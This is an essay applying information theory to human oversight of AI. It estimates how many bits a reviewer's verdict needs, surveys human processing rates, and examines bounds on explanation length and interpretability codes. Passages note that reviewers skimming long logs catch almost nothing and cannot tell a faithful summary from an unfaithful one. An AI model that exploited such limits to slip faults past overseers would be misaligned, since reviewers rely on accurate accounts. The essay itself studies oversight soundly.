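# How much explanation human overseers of AI can absorb: a rate-distortion view

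## Bits, lossy compression and the human reader

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is the practice of having a person judge, approve or correct what an AI system does. That person, the overseer, rarely sees everything the system computed and usually gets a shortened account, such as a summary, a list of reasons or a log of actions. Claude Shannon founded information theory in the 1940s to describe messages and the lines that carry them. One branch of it, rate-distortion theory, covers lossy compression, in which the original can't be rebuilt exactly from the short version. It gives the least information a short version must keep for the errors from relying on it to stay below a chosen level. In the 1950s, psychologists began to measure how much information people can process, using the same unit, the bit. Together, the two lines of work allow a rough estimate of how much of an explanation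 a person can absorb and how much a decision needs.

Suppose an AI system at a software company spends a night moving customer records from one database to another and leaves a 5,000-word log of commands, outputs and remarks on progress. A reviewer must then decide whether to keep the work or undo it. Information passes from the work to the log, from the log to what the reviewer takes in, and from there to the decision, and some of it can be lost at each step.

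### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. *A visual introduction to information theory* (Pinkard and Waller, 2022) explains it by elimination. Ruling out half of the probability gives one bit, so an outcome of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, and rare outcomes carry more than common ones. Entropy, written H(X), is the average information over all the outcomes of X. The paper's running example is an urn of marbles in four colours. If the colours are equally likely, each draw has an entropy of 2 bits, and the shortest code uses two binary digits per marble. If the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy falls to 1.75 bits. A code can achieve that average by using one digit for the most common colour, two for the next and three for each of the rarest two.

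The word "bit" also means a binary digit, which can carry less than one bit of information. Pinkard and Waller compare such a digit to a one-litre bottle holding half a litre of water. A log file of a million binary digits may hold far less than a million bits of information.

Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains on average once someone has learned Y. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

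I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

The mutual information between X and Y is the average number of bits a person gains about X from learning Y. It is zero when X and Y are independent, and it never exceeds the entropy of either.

A channel is anything that turns inputs into outputs with fixed probabilities. A telephone line is a channel, and a person who reads something and then answers can be treated as one too. A channel's capacity is the largest mutual information between input and output, per use or per second, that any choice of input probabilities can achieve. Shannon proved that a sender can make errors as rare as desired when transmitting at any rate below capacity, but not at any rate above it.

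The theorem with the most direct bearing on the reviewer is the data processing inequality. Let X be the right verdict, E the written account, M what the reviewer takes in and Z the verdict the reviewer gives. If each of these depends only on the one before it, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;M) ≤ I(X;E)

So no later step can restore what an earlier step dropped. If the account omits a failed backup, a reviewer can't discover the failure by reading the account carefully. But the chain no longer holds if the reviewer has a second source of information, such as prior knowledge of the database or their own count of its rows. The verdict can then contain more about the truth than the account did.

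### How many bits a yes or no needs

Distortion is the average cost of acting on the compressed version instead of the original. Somebody has to choose the measure of cost, a function d(x,z) for the harm done by using z when the truth is x. The rate-distortion function is then, in the form that Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues (2022), in *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning*, give it (they write an infimum, which makes no difference here):

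R(D) = min I(X;Z), subject to an average d(X,Z) of at most D

The minimum is over every possible way of producing Z from X. The inverse, called the distortion-rate function, gives the lowest distortion possible with R bits. R never rises as D grows, and the curve is convex, so each further equal cut in distortion takes at least as many extra bits as the last. R is zero wherever a fixed guess already meets the distortion target.

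For the reviewer, let d be 0 when the verdict is right and 1 when it is wrong, whichever way it is wrong. D is then simply the share of wrong verdicts. Let p be the share of the system's outputs that are faulty, and suppose p is at most one half. The formula needs one more function, the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability q:

h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

The derivation is short. Anyone who knows the verdict Z, and also knows whether Z was wrong, knows X. The uncertainty that Z leaves about X therefore cannot exceed the uncertainty about whether Z was wrong, and that is at most h(D). So I(X;Z) is at least h(p) − h(D). A reviewer whose approvals and rejections are wrong equally often reaches this bound exactly, which gives

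R(D) = h(p) − h(D) when D is below p, and R(D) = 0 otherwise

| Share of outputs that are faulty | Bits for 10% error | Bits for 5% error | Bits for 1% error | Bits for no error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

When half the outputs are faulty, h(p) is 1 and the formula becomes 1 − h(D), so holding errors to 10% takes about 0.53 bits. When only 5% are faulty, an error-free verdict takes just 0.29 bits, and holding errors to 1% takes about 0.21. Holding errors to 5% takes zero bits, because a reviewer who approves everything unread is wrong only when an output is faulty. A reviewer whose verdicts are 95% correct may therefore have read nothing. A permission prompt, where an AI agent asks a person to approve a single command, has the same yes-or-no form.

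The ideal reviewer with 0.21 bits rejects about 4% of outputs and is almost always right to. But roughly a fifth of the faulty outputs still get through, and about 96% of the reviewer's mistakes are missed faults. The overall error rate of 1% therefore makes the reviewer sound much better at catching faults than they are.

These results depend on counting the two kinds of error equally, which hardly anyone would do for a customer database. Undoing sound work wastes a night's computing, but keeping a corrupted copy could lose the data. Suppose a missed fault counts nineteen times as much as a wrongful rejection. Approving everything then gives an average penalty of 0.05 × 19 = 0.95 per output, the same as rejecting everything. At any weight above nineteen, rejecting everything is the better blind policy. Reducing the average penalty to 0.05, which approving everything achieved with no information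 under equal counting, now takes about 0.19 bits. The way to do this with the fewest bits is to reject one output in ten, which catches practically every fault and throws out as many sound outputs. For the same system and the same target of 0.05, the change in weighting therefore raises the requirement from zero to about two thirds of the total uncertainty about whether an output is faulty.

Nobody can send a fifth of a binary digit, but a note that covers hundreds of outputs and mentions only the exceptions can come close to that length per output on average. Receiving information also doesn't guarantee interpreting it correctly. Pinkard and Waller give the example of a decoder that swaps every colour for a different one, which loses no information but gets every answer wrong. A reviewer who had the meanings of "yes" and "no" reversed would make the same kind of error.

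### Words, bits of text and bits about the verdict

People who argue about how long an explanation should be tend to confuse three quantities. The first is the number of words, which is the easiest to count and the one designers usually limit. The second is the number of bits in the text, which measures how hard the text is to predict. Shannon estimated in 1951 that English prose has about one bit per character. The figure is low because a reader who has seen the beginning of a word or sentence can guess most of what follows. The third is the number of bits about the right verdict that the reader takes in, I(X;M), which cannot exceed 1 for a yes-or-no question.

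A passage can easily hold many bits but be of little use to the reviewer. Agent records are full of random identifiers, and one of 64 hexadecimal characters holds 256 bits, about as much as 45 words of ordinary prose, yet it has almost no bearing on whether the migration worked. The word "failed" in the right place has only six letters and may be enough to show that it didn't. At five or six characters a word, the reviewer's whole record holds about 27,500 bits if it is as predictable as English prose, while the verdict holds 0.29 bits when one output in twenty is faulty.

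Description length is the number of bits needed to state a hypothesis plus the number needed to correct its errors, and it belongs in the same category as the bits of text. The information bottleneck method compresses an input while keeping its information about a chosen target. The aim is to keep only the bits relevant to the question.

### What experimenters have measured

Early psychological work used absolute judgement tasks, in which the experimenter picks a stimulus at random from a known set, such as tones of different pitch, and the subject has to identify it with nothing to compare it to. Enlarging the set at first raises the mutual information between stimulus and answer, but then confusions offset the gain and it levels off. According to *Form and Function in Information for Visual Perception*, capacities measured this way averaged around 2.5 bits over many studies, and this was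 the basis for George Miller's 1956 paper on the number seven. A capacity of 2.5 bits is equivalent to telling between five and six categories apart without error. The limit is per judgement, not per unit of time. It suggests that if a confidence score were shown as one of a hundred shades of blue, the overseer would probably distinguish only five or six levels.

In 1952 W. E. Hick timed how quickly subjects pressed the key matching a lamp that lit up at random from a set of two to ten. Reaction time grew with the logarithm of the number of lamps, so doubling the alternatives added a roughly constant delay, a relation now called Hick's law. Ray Hyman repeated the work in 1953 with the choices expressed in bits and found that reaction time rose in a straight line, with a slope corresponding to about 5 bits per second. A straight line implies that people gain information at the same rate in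 easy and hard versions of the task, which Lam and Zénon, in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, call counterintuitive. But in their own experiments on tracking a moving target, the rate rose as the task got harder. Some of what looks like a fixed ceiling may therefore depend on how much effort the task calls for. In support of Hick's law, simulations in *Information-Theoretic Neural Decoding Reproduces Several Laws of Human Behavior* show that limits on what neurons can transmit are enough, at least in principle, to produce the straight line.

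*The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) gives a lower estimate of 3 to 4 bits per second for the capacity of cognitive control, which it defines as the processes that select and prioritise information on its way to conscious thought. The researchers varied the uncertainty of the stimuli and how long subjects saw them, then fitted a model to the relation between accuracy and information rate.

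Speech looks faster. Christophe Coupé and colleagues (2019) estimated the information per syllable in 17 languages and multiplied it by the number of syllables speakers produce per second. According to CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, the languages range from 5 to 8 bits per syllable, but the denser ones are spoken more slowly, so speakers of all of them produce about 39 bits per second. Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, found a third of that in recorded English conversations, an average of 13 bits per second, or 4 bits per word. They had a language model estimate the probability of each word given roughly the previous half-minute of talk. Their figure is lower because context makes words easier to predict. For example, "protein" is a rare word, but it is hardly a surprise at the end of a sentence about eating more fish.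 Both studies estimated what speakers produce, and neither tested what a listener could use afterwards, so even 13 bits per second is probably too high for an overseer.

The most quoted number is 10 bits per second, from Zheng and Meister's *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), which gathers measurements from most of a century. They count how many distinct actions a person could have taken in a given time, including only differences that matter to the task. In typing, for example, they ignore how hard the typist hits the keys. An expert types 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second, which at one bit per character makes 10 bits per second. To exclude the speed of the fingers, they also looked at blindfolded speedcubing, where the player studies a Rubik's cube first and then solves it unseen. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements and a record holder inspected it for 5.5 seconds, which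 gives 11.8 bits per second for the inspection alone. Memorising the order of a shuffled deck of cards in under 13 seconds comes to about 18 bits per second. The senses, by contrast, gather about a billion bits per second.

Zheng and Meister consider many of the estimates behind their figure of 10 bits per second accurate to within a factor of two. Some are well above 10, including 30 to 50 bits per second for recognising objects and 28 to 45 for reading. The reading figure counts the characters that pass the eye and assumes one bit for each. They also answer the most common objection, that a single glance seems to take in far more than 10 bits per second would allow. They reply that sharp vision covers only a few degrees around the point of gaze, and that everything else seems detailed because we can look there next.

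Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. For conscious tasks, Sauerbrei found the argument "pretty airtight", and judging an AI system's record is a conscious task. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, argues that the figure measures choices that change the outcome of a task, made through a natural body and a fixed interface. Whether the brain processes plans or meanings faster than it makes these choices is still an empirical question. An overseer's verdict is a choice, so faster internal processing would help only if it improved that choice.

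*Information Theory and Cognition*, a review, recalls that Shannon warned against borrowing loosely from information theory, which was "essentially, a branch of mathematics", and that the psychologist Lee Cronbach argued strongly against applying it indiscriminately to psychology. The theory describes whole collections of possible messages with known probabilities, whereas a reader has to understand the particular message in front of them. Nobody can list the possible contents of an argument about a database the way one can list the arrangements of a cube. These rates are best treated as orders of magnitude, between a few bits and a few dozen bits per second.

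### Twenty seconds with a 5,000-word record

Order-of-magnitude figures are enough for a useful estimate. If the reviewer reads 240 words a minute, an ordinary pace for continuous prose, that is four words a second. At five or six characters a word and one bit per character, the reviewer reads about 22 bits of text a second. In 20 seconds the reviewer covers about 80 words, or 440 bits, which is 1.6% of the record. Reading all of it would take 21 minutes, and probably longer, since command output is harder to read than prose.

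Suppose that 5% of such jobs are faulty and that each fault shows in one short passage, equally likely to be anywhere in the record. A reviewer who reads one 80-word stretch, and rejects the work only if the fault appears there, catches 1.6% of faults and lowers the error rate from 5% to 4.92%. The mutual information between the right verdict and the reviewer's is about 0.0035 bits. An error rate of 1% would need 0.21 bits.

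If the same reviewer instead reads an 80-word summary that mentions the fault nine times out of ten and never reports one that isn't there, the error rate drops to 0.5%. The reviewer's verdict then carries 0.24 bits about the truth, about seventy times as much as before, although the reading time is the same and the text contains roughly the same number of bits.

The improvement did not depend on the reviewer's reading speed. In 20 seconds, a reviewer can take in 200 bits at 10 bits per second, or 60 at the 3 bits per second of Wu and colleagues, and the verdict needs less than one. Human capacity severely limits searching a long record but barely limits understanding the answer once somebody has found it. Whoever writes the summary now does that search. If the summary names only one fault in ten, the verdict carries about 0.02 bits, but the 80 words may read just as smoothly, and the reviewer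 cannot tell the two summaries apart in 20 seconds. The summary's usefulness therefore depends on its faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the system actually computes or did.

### Chunks and shared knowledge

Miller's paper concerned memory as well as judgement, and the two limits are different in kind. Later retellings, such as the one in *Artificial Stupidity*, usually give the memory limit as about seven concepts, plus or minus two. The unit is the chunk, which is whatever a person has learned to treat as one item. Someone who can hold seven items can hold seven binary digits, or 7 bits. If they learn to read binary digits in threes, so that 101 is "five" and 110 is "six", they can still hold seven items, but these now carry 21 bits. The memory champions in Zheng and Meister's survey do something similar on a larger scale, placing what they have to remember along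 an imagined walk through a familiar neighbourhood, but this takes time. The record holder for binary digits memorised 1,467 in five minutes, which is about 5 bits per second.

Chunks suit an overseer who has the right training. "Rolled back the migration" is a single item for a database engineer and a dozen separate steps for a newcomer. But the engineer fills in the usual steps from memory. If the system skipped one of them, the engineer will read the phrase and assume that step was done.

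Ordinary language may owe some of its structure to limits of this sort. Futrell and Hahn (2025), in *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing*, simulated codes with low predictive information, which is the mutual information between a sequence's past and future. These codes broke messages into groups of nearly independent features, much like words and phrases, and real languages had lower predictive information than comparison baselines. If so, an account written in plain sentences instead of raw numbers is already partly chunked for the reader.

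A receiver who already knows more needs fewer bits, because the information in a word w is −log₂ p(w|C), where C is everything the receiver already knows. Pointing out one file among 1,024 takes 10 bits, but only 2 if both parties know that the fault lies in one of the four files edited today. Jiang describes conversation in these terms, arguing that a short sentence can convey a great deal because the speakers already share a language, a history and a situation, and the sentence only has to pick out and update part of what they share. Likewise, knowing that faults are rare reduced the uncertainty about the verdict from 1 bit to 0.29 before the reviewer read anything.

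The saving depends on the sender knowing what the receiver knows, and in conversation people keep checking. Bergey and DeDeo found that listeners say something like "yeah" or "mhm" about every 23 seconds on average. The speaker's words grow more predictable before these responses and carry more new information again afterwards. Listeners seem to be signalling that they are ready for more. The reviewer with the 5,000-word record can't send such a signal. The record's length and its assumptions about the reader were settled the night before, and a reviewer who gets lost on the second page can only reread it, look for an explanation elsewhere or approve anyway.

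## How long a faithful explanation must be

Designers usually set the length of an explanation before anyone reads it, so it would help them to know how short it can be before it misdescribes the system. Researchers have tried to calculate this minimum in at least three ways. They have counted the inputs an explanation must mention, measured the length of the shortest program that imitates the system, and added the length of an explanation to the length of the corrections it needs.

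### Keeping the inputs that matter

Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, introduced a method for classifiers, which are programs that score how likely an input is to belong to some class. The method looks for the parts of one particular input that settle its score. It keeps those parts, replaces everything else with random values and measures how far the score moves. Let x be the input, Φ(x) its score between 0 and 1, S the set of features kept, and y the input after the random replacement. Then

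D(S) = the average of ½(Φ(x) − Φ(y))²

R(ε) = the size of the smallest S for which D(S) is at most ε

The rate here is a number of features, not a number of bits.

Suppose a program checks overnight database migrations using four yes-or-no features. It flags a job if the backup failed, or if the row counts differ and the error log has entries. The fourth feature, whether the job ran at a weekend, doesn't affect the result. On Tuesday night the backup succeeds, but the row counts differ and the log has entries, so the program flags the job with a score of 1. If fair coin tosses replace the features left out of an explanation, the distortions are as follows.

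| Features kept | Chance that the program still flags the job | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 0.1875 |
| Row counts differ | 75% | 0.125 |
| Row counts differ, log has entries | 100% | 0 |
| Backup succeeded | 25% | 0.375 |
| Backup succeeded, row counts differ | 50% | 0.25 |

R(0) is therefore 2, R(0.125) is 1 and R(0.1875) is 0. The backup did succeed, and the program uses that feature, but mentioning it alone is worse than saying nothing, because a reader who knew only that would expect the program to pass the job.

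The coin tosses represent what a reader assumes about anything the explanation omits, and here that reader thinks a backup is as likely to fail as to succeed. Suppose instead that each of the three warning signs appears independently in one job in twenty. Then differing row counts alone give only a 10% chance of a flag, and the explanation needs two features instead of one to meet a tolerance of 0.125. In their image experiments, Macdonald and colleagues drew the random values from a bell-shaped distribution fitted to the training data. That distribution describes the images, but a person looking at one might expect something quite different.

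Low distortion means that the kept features reproduce the program's score, not that the score is right. If a badly built checker flagged every weekend job, "it ran on a Saturday" would be a perfect one-feature explanation. That explanation would help a reviewer only because the reviewer already knows that running on a Saturday doesn't cause a job to corrupt a database.

### Why the smallest set is hard to find

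Four features have 16 subsets, few enough to check by hand. With d features there are 2^d subsets, and testing even one of them exactly can require averaging over an enormous number of ways to fill in the other features. For yes-or-no features, Macdonald and colleagues call a set δ-relevant if the classifier keeps its answer with probability at least δ when coin tosses supply the other features. This is the same as a distortion of at most (1 − δ)/2. They show that deciding whether a δ-relevant set of at most k features exists is complete for the complexity class NP^PP, for any δ from one half up to but not including 1. NP covers problems where a proposed solution is quick to check, and PP covers problems of deciding whether a majority of random trials would succeed. This problem combines the two because someone has to propose a set, and checking it requires a count over random completions.

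Even finding an approximately smallest set is hard in the worst case. Keeping all d features gives a set at most d times the smallest size. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest size, for any α between 0 and 1. With 10,000 features and α = 0.1, that factor is about 4,000.

The proof starts from the satisfiability problem, which asks whether any assignment of true and false values makes a given logical formula true. The researchers build a classifier that outputs yes if the formula holds or if every switch in a long row of extra switches is on. They ask for an explanation of the input in which everything is on. If some assignment satisfies the formula, fixing a small set of features keeps the output at yes almost regardless of the rest. If no assignment does, only the switches can produce a yes, and the explanation has to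 list nearly all of them. An algorithm that could tell the short explanation from the long one, even approximately, would therefore solve satisfiability. Neural networks of moderate size can compute such classifiers, so the result applies to them too.

Trained networks may be easier to explain than circuits built to be difficult. To explain a trained network's output, Macdonald and colleagues give each input feature a relevance between 0 and 1 and search for the values that minimise the distortion plus a penalty on total relevance. They compared their method with others on 50 handwritten digits and 50 colour photographs. For each image, they started from a random image, restored the original pixels from most to least relevant, and tracked the distortion. On the digits, distortion fell fastest with their method. On the photographs it also fell fastest at first, but their method didn't give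 the lowest distortion at every rate. For one handwritten six, their method highlighted an area at the top that distinguishes a six from a zero or an eight. These tests measure how the network responds to the pixels, not whether a person shown the same pixels could predict that response.

### The shortest program that imitates the system

A set of features explains one decision, whereas Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, considers explanations of a whole system. Rao treats the system as a function f and the explanation as a simpler function g that takes the same inputs and gives approximately the same outputs. Rao measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of 10,000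 ones in a row. A program for this string needs little more than an instruction to print a one and the number of repetitions, and that number takes about 13 bits. But fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length have a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string. For a function g, K(g) is the length of the shortest program that computes g on every input.

Rao then defines the explanation complexity:

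κ(δ) = the smallest K(g) among all functions g whose error against f is at most δ

The error can be an average over typical inputs or the worst error on any input. A perfect explanation is as complex as the system, so κ(0) = K(f). By Rao's complexity gap theorem, g differs from f on at least one input if K(g) is less than K(f) − c, for some constant c. Otherwise, g and f would be the same function, and the shortest program for g would also compute f.

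A guarantee that an explanation differs from the system on at least one input is weak, because the differences may be rare. Suppose a system has 20 yes-or-no inputs, and so about a million possible cases, and follows a 100-bit rule except in 1,000 cases scattered at random. Listing those exceptions takes about 11,500 bits, so the rule has less than 1% of the system's complexity, yet it is right in 99.9% of cases. That may satisfy a reviewer, but not if the exceptions are the cases where the system deletes a backup. Neither average error nor worst-case error weights mistakes by the harm they do. The exceptions barely raise the average error, and with yes-or-no outputs the worst-case error is the same whether a rule fails once or always.

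Rao concludes that no set of regulations can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible explanation error. If people can only understand programs up to a certain length, this holds for worst-case error in sufficiently complex systems. It doesn't follow for average error, as the 100-bit rule shows.

Rao also estimates lengths for smooth systems, whose output changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs. One can explain such a system by dividing the space of inputs into a grid and storing one output per cell. Suppose L is 1, each input variable lies between 0 and 1, and the explanation must be accurate to within δ = 0.1. A system with two input variables then needs 64 cells, and one with ten needs about a trillion. These grids are sufficient for any such system, but a particular system may need a far shorter explanation. A system that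 always gives the same output is also smooth, and one stored number explains it exactly, which contradicts the lower bound that Rao states for all smooth functions. A single decision is easier to explain. Within a distance of δ/L from its input, one stored output is accurate enough for any smooth system, although "the score stays near 0.7 around here" gives little reason for the decision.

### What the rate-distortion bound adds

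Rao links these ideas to rate-distortion theory with the inequality

κ(δ) ≥ R(δ) − O(1)

where O(1) stands for a constant that doesn't grow with the complexity of f. Rao defines R(δ) only as the minimum number of bits that represent f with distortion at most δ. But κ(δ) is already a minimum number of bits that does this, namely the length of a program. How much the inequality says therefore depends on which representations count towards R.

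If R allows programs in another general-purpose language, the two sides differ by at most a constant, because adding a fixed-length compiler translates a program from one language into the other. The bound then adds no information beyond this. If R allows only a more restricted code, such as a table of every output, the inequality can be false, since a short program may generate a very long table.

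Using Shannon's own rate-distortion function, R(D), doesn't fix the bound. R(D) averages over the different objects a source can produce, whereas Rao's f is one fixed system. A source that always produces the same object has zero entropy, so its R(δ) is zero at every δ. The inequality then reduces to κ(δ) being at least minus a constant, which is true of any length. Rao does use a probability distribution over the system's inputs, but it only determines how much each error counts, and the system itself is still fixed.

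Vereshchagin and Vitányi develop a rate-distortion theory for individual objects in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*. They define the rate for a string as the lowest Kolmogorov complexity of any description within distortion δ of it. This is κ(δ) with a string in place of the AI system, so it can't serve as an independent bound on κ(δ) either. They prove that individual strings can have rate-distortion curves of very many shapes, often quite unlike Shannon's, and that averaging over a source partly removes the difference. If AI systems behave similarly, a short rule might describe one system as soon as small errors are acceptable, while another of equal complexity still needs a description almost as long as before. Knowing the average curve for such systems wouldn't tell a regulator which kind they had.

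In *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data*, de Rooij and Vitányi estimated such curves with ordinary data compressors, so they didn't have to know what they call an "elusive source distribution". Such estimates give only an upper bound on the true value. An accurate explanation proves that κ(δ) is no greater than its length, but a shorter one may exist. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, and Grünwald and Vitányi note that one generally can't tell whether an approximation is already close. This limits Rao's suggestion that regulators should check whether an explainability requirement is mathematically feasible before they impose it. An explanation that meets the requirement is enough to show that it is feasible, but proving that it isn't takes a lower bound on κ(δ), and there is no general method for computing one.

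### A constant of hundreds of bits

The constant in these theorems matters more for explanations than for most uses of the theory. An object's complexity can differ between two general-purpose languages by up to the length of the compiler between them. Rao calls the difference negligible for sufficiently complex functions. That is reasonable for f, but the explanation g is supposed to be short. Grünwald and Vitányi describe the theory as inherently asymptotic, meaning it deals with how complexity grows as objects get longer. In their view, a statement that a particular object has a particular complexity "is not very meaningful".

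In 1965 Kolmogorov guessed at the size of the constant. *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004) quotes him as expecting reasonable languages to agree to within hundreds of bits, rather than tens of thousands. That was close enough to speak of the complexity of *War and Peace*, which is around three million bits at one bit per character. But the 80-word summary of the overnight migration came to about 440 bits, so a disagreement of a few hundred bits could nearly double its length or reduce it almost to zero.

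Later work hasn't solved the problem. According to *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008), the constant is always large enough to produce very different values, especially for short strings. Researchers could agree on a standard machine, but *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) reports no consensus on which one.

### Counting the corrections

The minimum description length principle avoids the search for the shortest possible program. Its users choose a code in advance and compare explanations within it by their description length,

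L(H) + L(D|H)

where the first term is for stating the hypothesis H and the second for correcting its errors about the data D. Suppose the migration moved 1,024 files, so that naming one file takes 10 bits, and 40 of them arrived damaged. With made-up but plausible lengths for the statements, three explanations compare like this.

| Explanation | Bits to state it | Files it gets wrong | Bits to list them | Total |
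|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every file arrived intact | 10 | 40 | 400 | 410 |
| Only files with an accented letter in the name arrived damaged | 60 | 3 | 30 | 90 |
| The same, with a further rule for the remaining three | 110 | 0 | 0 | 110 |

The explanation about accented letters is six times as long as the claim that everything arrived intact, but its total is less than a quarter as large. The further rule takes 50 bits to state and saves only 30, so by this measure it isn't worth including.

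A reviewer may not receive that total, however. If they read the 60-bit explanation without the corrections, they remain wrong about three files. Each correction also takes 10 bits, whether the file holds the payroll or old photographs. L(D|H) measures distortion by the number of bits needed to describe each mistake, which may have little to do with how serious the mistake is.

### Sparse autoencoders as a code

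Researchers have applied the principle to the inside of neural networks. The smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, has an activation of 768 numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word). People can rarely interpret the individual numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of features, each a direction in the space of those 768 numbers. It rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features with different strengths. People can often tell what a feature responds to, such as the letter P in a certain context.

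Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat this as a message in two parts, the dictionary and then the list of active features for each token. Naming one feature takes the logarithm of the dictionary's size, and its strength takes B further bits, so the list for one token needs at most about

(number of active features) × (B + log₂ of the dictionary size)

With B set to 7, they compare an existing sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 with two extremes. One sends the raw activation. The other uses a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible 128-token text, so only one feature is active at a time.

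| Method | Numbers or features sent | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, 25,000 features | 65 | 1,405 |
| Raw activation | 768 | 5,376 |
| One entry for every possible text | 1 | 2,006 |

The paper gives 13,993 for the giant dictionary, apparently because it multiplies by the 7 bits where the formula adds them. The sparse autoencoder still has the shortest code, but it recovers only 93% of the variance in the activations, while the other two methods are exact.

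These figures also leave out the dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues justify this by pointing out that the dictionary's size is fixed, while the lists grow with the amount of text. At 7 bits per number, the 25,000 features take about 134 million bits. The sparse autoencoder saves 3,971 bits per token compared with the raw activation, so its savings exceed the size of its dictionary after about 34,000 tokens, but no amount of text would make up for the size of the dictionary of all possible texts.

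An overseer who wants to understand one sentence has to learn what the features mean before a list of them is any use, and can't spread that effort over many sentences. Natural language autoencoders are meant to remove this step by describing activations in English. Even an overseer who knew the whole dictionary would have to keep 65 features in mind for each token, and people can hold only about seven items. At Zheng and Meister's 10 bits per second, each token would take well over two minutes.

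Some evidence suggests that shorter codes correspond to more natural explanations. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders of different sizes, all with the same reconstruction error, on images of handwritten digits. Small dictionaries with many active features produced tiny fragments, while very large dictionaries with few active features produced features close to whole memorised digits. A dictionary of intermediate size gave the shortest total description, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. The researchers judged by eye that the strokes were more meaningful, and did not test whether the strokes helped other people understand the network better.

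Counting bits can also favour a different set of features from counting active features. Suppose features A and B are each present 10% of the time, independently. Describing them separately takes 0.94 bits on average. Replacing them with three features, for A alone, B alone and both together, reduces the average number of active features from 0.20 to 0.19 but lengthens the description to 0.95 bits. If A and B instead occur together 9% of the time, the same replacement shortens the description to 0.60 bits. Minimising only the number of active features would favour the replacement in both cases, although it shortens the description only in the second.

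Besides shortness, Ayonrinde and colleagues require that a reader can understand each feature separately and add the meanings together. They require this because 25,000 features form over 300 million pairs, and nobody can memorize how the features in every pair interact.

### Complexity and faithfulness

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, extend the description-length approach from activations to the structure of a whole model. They read L(H) as the complexity of an explanation and L(D|H) as its faithfulness, the information needed to correct the explanation to match the model. They set a limit on unfaithfulness and look for the least complex explanation within it, which is again a rate-distortion problem. They don't need to trade the two off in a single total because the model is fully known.

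Gauderis and colleagues also set a stricter standard for faithfulness than Rao does, requiring an explanation to be detailed enough to reconstruct each component it covers, within the chosen tolerance. Rao compares outputs, so an explanation can score perfectly while describing steps the system never takes. The stricter standard is closer to what a reviewer needs to predict how the system will behave on untested inputs.

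Their worked example is a small linear model that identifies an animal and its colour from 64 numbers. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 bits for each box or wire in a diagram of the model.

| Description of the model | Bits for the diagram | Bits for the weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block | 48 | 2,048 | 2,096 |
| Animal and colour parts that share an intermediate step | 160 | 1,664 | 1,824 |
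| Animal and colour parts kept separate | 144 | 1,600 | 1,744 |

The diagram with separate parts is three times as long as the single block, but the total description is 352 bits shorter because the parts contain fewer weights. Multiplying the animal part's two consecutive linear steps into one would shorten the total further, to 1,136 bits. That might help a reader, or it might remove an intermediate step that made the calculation easier to follow.

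The bit count can't settle this, and Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that the complexity of an explanation depends on the person interpreting it. They split it into the bits needed to describe the model's parts and the bits needed to relate those parts to human concepts, and prove that the sum is an upper limit on the shortest description of the explanation. They then work on reducing the first number, which a computer can measure. By their criterion, a shorter description gives a better explanation only if the reduction at least offsets any added difficulty of interpretation. Separating the animal and colour parts shortens the description by 80 bits, and they count this as an improvement because they assume separate parts are no harder to understand. The assumption is plausible, but they don't measure the difficulty.

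If a code always gives shorter descriptions to models that are easier to interpret, then shortening the description never makes the explanation worse. But to choose such a code, someone would first have to know which models people find easier to interpret.

### The reader's own code

The first 40 binary digits of π after the point look random to nearly everyone, although a short program can generate any number of them. Romano, Sigman and Figueira (2013), in *LT^2C^2*, use this example to show that a general-purpose programming language is a poor model of how people find patterns. The shortest program for a string can also be longer than the description a person needs. For any string, some language has a single symbol that stands for the whole string, and a trained reader's chunks work like such symbols.

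Romano and colleagues tried to measure the code people use. They designed a small language with operations such as printing and repeating. They kept it too weak to exploit the pattern in π so that a computer could always find the length of a sequence's shortest description. They then asked people with a good understanding of probability to produce random sequences of zeros and ones. These sequences had shorter descriptions than those from a computer's random number generator, and they became simpler as the participants tired. When the researchers fitted the language to part of one person's output, it predicted the rest of that person's output better than a version fitted to the average, so people differ in the patterns they use even in a task this simple.

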